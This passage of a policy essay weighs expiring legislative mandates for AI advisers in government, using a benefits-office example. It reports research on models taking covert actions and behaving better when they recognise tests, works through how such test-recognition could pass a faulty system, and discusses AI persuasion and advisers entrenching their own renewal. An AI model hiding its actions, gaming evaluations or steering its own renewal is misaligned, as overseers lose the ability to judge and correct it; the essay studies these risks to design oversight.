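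Those experiments mostly show people failing to learn a skill, whereas the benefits reviewers are already skilled. In the best-known study of experienced workers, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI assistance found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to this study: it covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures did not fall significantly.

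The case for lasting skill loss among experienced staff is therefore weak, but the table depends only on staff leaving. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing a system does not bring back the staff who left, or the unwritten knowledge and confidence in human judgment that were lost with them.

A defender of the adviser could reply that governments depend on many things they cannot easily drop, and that smaller staffs are the reason to buy the system. Governments can also change suppliers. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about eight months, though with other companies' models, so a legislature that dislikes a particular adviser can threaten to switch. But if it wants fewer decisions to rest on AI at all, the office has to keep paying people who can do the work, even though the adviser makes them look unnecessary.

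### Whether reviewers have other sources

The office and the supplier know the adviser best, and both want its mandate renewed. An outside evaluator could test the adviser instead, but some models can detect when they are being tested.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes work with OpenAI to train models to take fewer covert actions, or steps that hide what they are doing. The training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent. But o3's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the rate of covert actions changed when researchers added or removed these mentions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 behaving better when it suspected a test. In a separate OpenAI training run with no safety training, the share of tests that the model recognized as tests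 rose from 2 percent to about 21 percent.

deVadoss calculated how much this could distort an approval. Suppose the law allows a failure rate of 5 percent, and a system really fails in 6 percent of cases. If it recognized every test and failed 60 percent less often in them, it would pass a 400-case test 74 percent of the time. If it recognized half the tests, it would pass 9 percent of the time.

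His remedy is to test the system on real work. Before the work begins, an auditor randomly chooses which future cases to check and publishes the choice in a coded form that nobody can read or alter. The system cannot behave differently in the chosen cases, because nothing marks them out until the auditor reveals the list. Under this method, the same faulty system would pass only 0.2 percent of the time. All these figures come from calculations and simulations, not from tests of a real model. The method also needs someone independent to judge the chosen cases afterwards.

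Even a fair audit can miss a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose the adviser fails 2 percent of claimants in general but 15 percent of those with a rare condition, who make up 1 percent of the total. The adviser would pass a 400-case audit about 85 percent of the time. deVadoss estimates that reviewers would need 31,200 cases to check that group properly.

Reviewers can check benefits decisions, because a claimant either qualified or did not, but nobody can tell within a two-year term whether advice on industrial policy or a military threat was right. For such advice, Caputo suggests requiring reasons and records, which courts use to supervise agencies whose technical judgments they cannot assess. He also expects tools that inspect a model's workings to reveal more than overseers can learn about a human official. Until they do, reviewers of strategic advice will depend mostly on the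 people who use it.

Reviewers also need to know what a lapse would cost. By deVadoss's rule, handing cases back to people is worthwhile only if the extra cost per case is less than the harm it prevents. If a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm and the adviser is wrong in 20 percent of cases while staff are wrong in 1 percent, each transferred case prevents $190 of harm on average. If each transfer costs an extra $250, the office would do better to keep the faulty adviser. Counting only the adviser's mistakes would make withdrawal look worthwhile however much it cost.

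### Whether the adviser shapes its own renewal

The adviser's backers could use it to draft the evidence for renewal, answer members' questions and prepare officials for hearings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in text conversations about policy or charitable giving. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

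The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. People rarely noticed which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

The participants were paid survey volunteers talking to a system instructed to persuade them. Legislators also face opposing pressure from party leaders, staff and lobbyists, and their adviser need not be instructed to argue for itself. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

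These results suggest that the legislature could bar the office from using the adviser to prepare its renewal documents, limit AI-written submissions to the length of a human-written one, or stop accepting evidence several months before the vote. Such rules would help limit the adviser's influence on members who encounter it only at renewal, but would do little for officials who consult it every day, because its influence on them has no time to fade.

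An AI adviser can influence its own renewal without arguing for it. A commenter on the forum post *Types of handoff to AIs* imagines a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI system's briefings, and calls this a handoff of decisions "in disguise". Such a president would probably defend the adviser sincerely. Users can be loyal to a system without any prompting from it, as the protests that brought back GPT-4o showed. A rule that keeps the adviser out of the renewal file would not remove its influence on the people who write the file.

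### Whether expiry ends its influence

If an AI adviser's mandate lapses at the benefits office, the tax office may still run the same model and pass on its assessments. Reviewers may also keep using checklists that the adviser drafted, or consult a chatbot on their own phones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system's formal authority does not fully describe its practical influence, since the system can act through whoever holds the power to decide.

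Engineers can make expiry more complete for systems that act on their own. In the five-plane design, a permission that one agent passes to another cannot outlast the original, and the software deletes expired permissions instead of just marking them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that removing a system's access stops it from working, but its legal authority must also be revoked to settle the status of anything it does afterwards. The article also repeats legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that stopping an agent may require stopping each of its sub-agents.

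Neither measure can take back advice that an official has already accepted. A legislature can limit an AI system's influence more effectively by restricting the decision instead of the software. For example, a law could bar any office from stopping a payment on any AI system's recommendation without a current mandate. Enforcing it would require a record of each consultation, but the FBI's filtering tools show how staff can get the same information without leaving one. Expiry should therefore be more reliable at ending an AI system's power to act than at ending its influence.

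### Whether one term can suit changing systems

If a supplier replaced its model every four months, a two-year mandate would cover six versions, so most of the evidence at renewal would concern systems the office no longer used.

A four-month mandate would create other problems. If each review took 540 staff hours, as an early Texas review did, three reviews a year would occupy nearly one full-time employee per adviser, and a department with 50 advisers would need about 45 reviewers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how people who must approve an agent's actions too often get tired and grant broad standing approvals. If they approve too rarely, agents keep powers they no longer need.

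Frequent renewals also create more chances for a mistake. deVadoss simulated 24 approvals in a row, in which some of the systems were just bad enough to fail the legal standard. With the same test every time, at least one bad system got through in 23 percent of the runs. Halving the permitted chance of error at each renewal cut this to about 1 percent, but the test then approved only 21 percent of the acceptable systems. Regulators have to decide whether they would rather approve more bad systems or reject more acceptable ones.

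The way around this is to separate the office's mandate from the approval of each version. The legislature would vote every few years on what the office may use AI advice for. An evaluator would approve each version of the system, and that approval would end whenever the supplier changed the model, as deVadoss proposes. Much of what legislators need to know carries over from one model to the next, such as how often staff overrule the adviser and how well they work without it. The separation fails if a new model can do far more than the old one and the mandate is loosely worded. For example, a mandate to "assist with case reviews" could allow anything from correcting spelling to deciding every claim.

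### Five ways to design the mandate

| Design | What it would do in the benefits office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower mandate as the fallback | The adviser keeps a limited role if nobody acts | It never fully expires |
| A separate evaluator | Checks a hidden sample of real cases | Works only where answers can be checked |
| Regular work without the adviser | Keeps reviewers in practice | Uses up much of the savings |
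| A vote on renewal alone | Members can refuse without losing another bill | Members can still demand unrelated favors |
| A spending limit on named uses | Bars the office from stopping payments on AI advice | Misses uses that nobody named |

The narrower mandate best protects the legislature in the benefits example. Suppose the first law lets the office use the adviser to recheck 70 percent of cases for three years, after which the figure drops to 40 percent unless the legislature agrees to another figure. The legislature gets what it wants if nobody acts, so it can turn down any other offer, even if every reviewer has left. However, this design limits only how much the office uses the adviser, so a legislature that comes to distrust the adviser would still have to pass a law to remove it.

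If staff regularly do some work without the adviser, the office can still remove it completely. For every ten reviewers the office retains, the most the adviser's backers can get falls by five points. If the office randomly assigns cases to staff working with and without the adviser, it also learns which method leads to fewer mistakes, and those reviewing the mandate at renewal can use the results.

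For an expiring mandate to limit an AI adviser, the staff must handle whole cases themselves. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a forum post about letting AI systems make important decisions, argues that judging someone else's solution does not exercise the ability to produce one. Reviewers can still sound competent long after they lose that ability, and good performance by the AI hides the loss. Better software may slow the decline, though it cannot replace a reviewer who has left. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) studies assistants that prompt users to notice how much they rely on the AI.

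An evaluator is less useful if the office cannot do without the AI, because legislators will renew the adviser's mandate even when they learn that its advice is poor. The evaluator also needs protection from the officials who use the adviser. Inspectors general lack this protection because the president can dismiss them.

A separate vote takes little effort and is worth having, though the June 2026 lapse shows that members may use it to fight about an appointment instead. Unlike the researchers under the gun rider, a claimant whose payments stopped because of a forbidden use would have a reason to sue, as the cannabis growers did, and might persuade a court to enforce the spending limit.

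### What expiry adds to an off switch

An expiry date may seem redundant because officials can usually stop using an adviser whenever they like, but GideonF (2025) explains in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* why people might never do so. Even if AI systems always shut down on request, stopping them could be too disruptive once other work depended on them. Organizations that stopped could also lose to rivals that did not, so each might wait for the others to go first.

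A legislature that cannot accept the disruption of a lapse will renew the mandate, just as a minister who cannot accept the disruption of a shutdown will leave the system on. Expiry does help when each office is unwilling to give up its adviser before the others do, because one law can end all their mandates on the same day. That law applies only within one government, so it would not reassure a defense ministry worried about a foreign rival.

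The larger difference is that the minister who uses the adviser usually controls the off switch, whereas an expiry date lets either house end the mandate by declining to renew it. The switch is still necessary, because a fault that appears in the third month of a term must be dealt with before the renewal vote.

Unlike a switch, renewal could also help an office defend its adviser in court. If members extended the adviser's mandate without examining it, the office could cite their vote against a claimant, as the government did with the unchanged renewals of Section 215.
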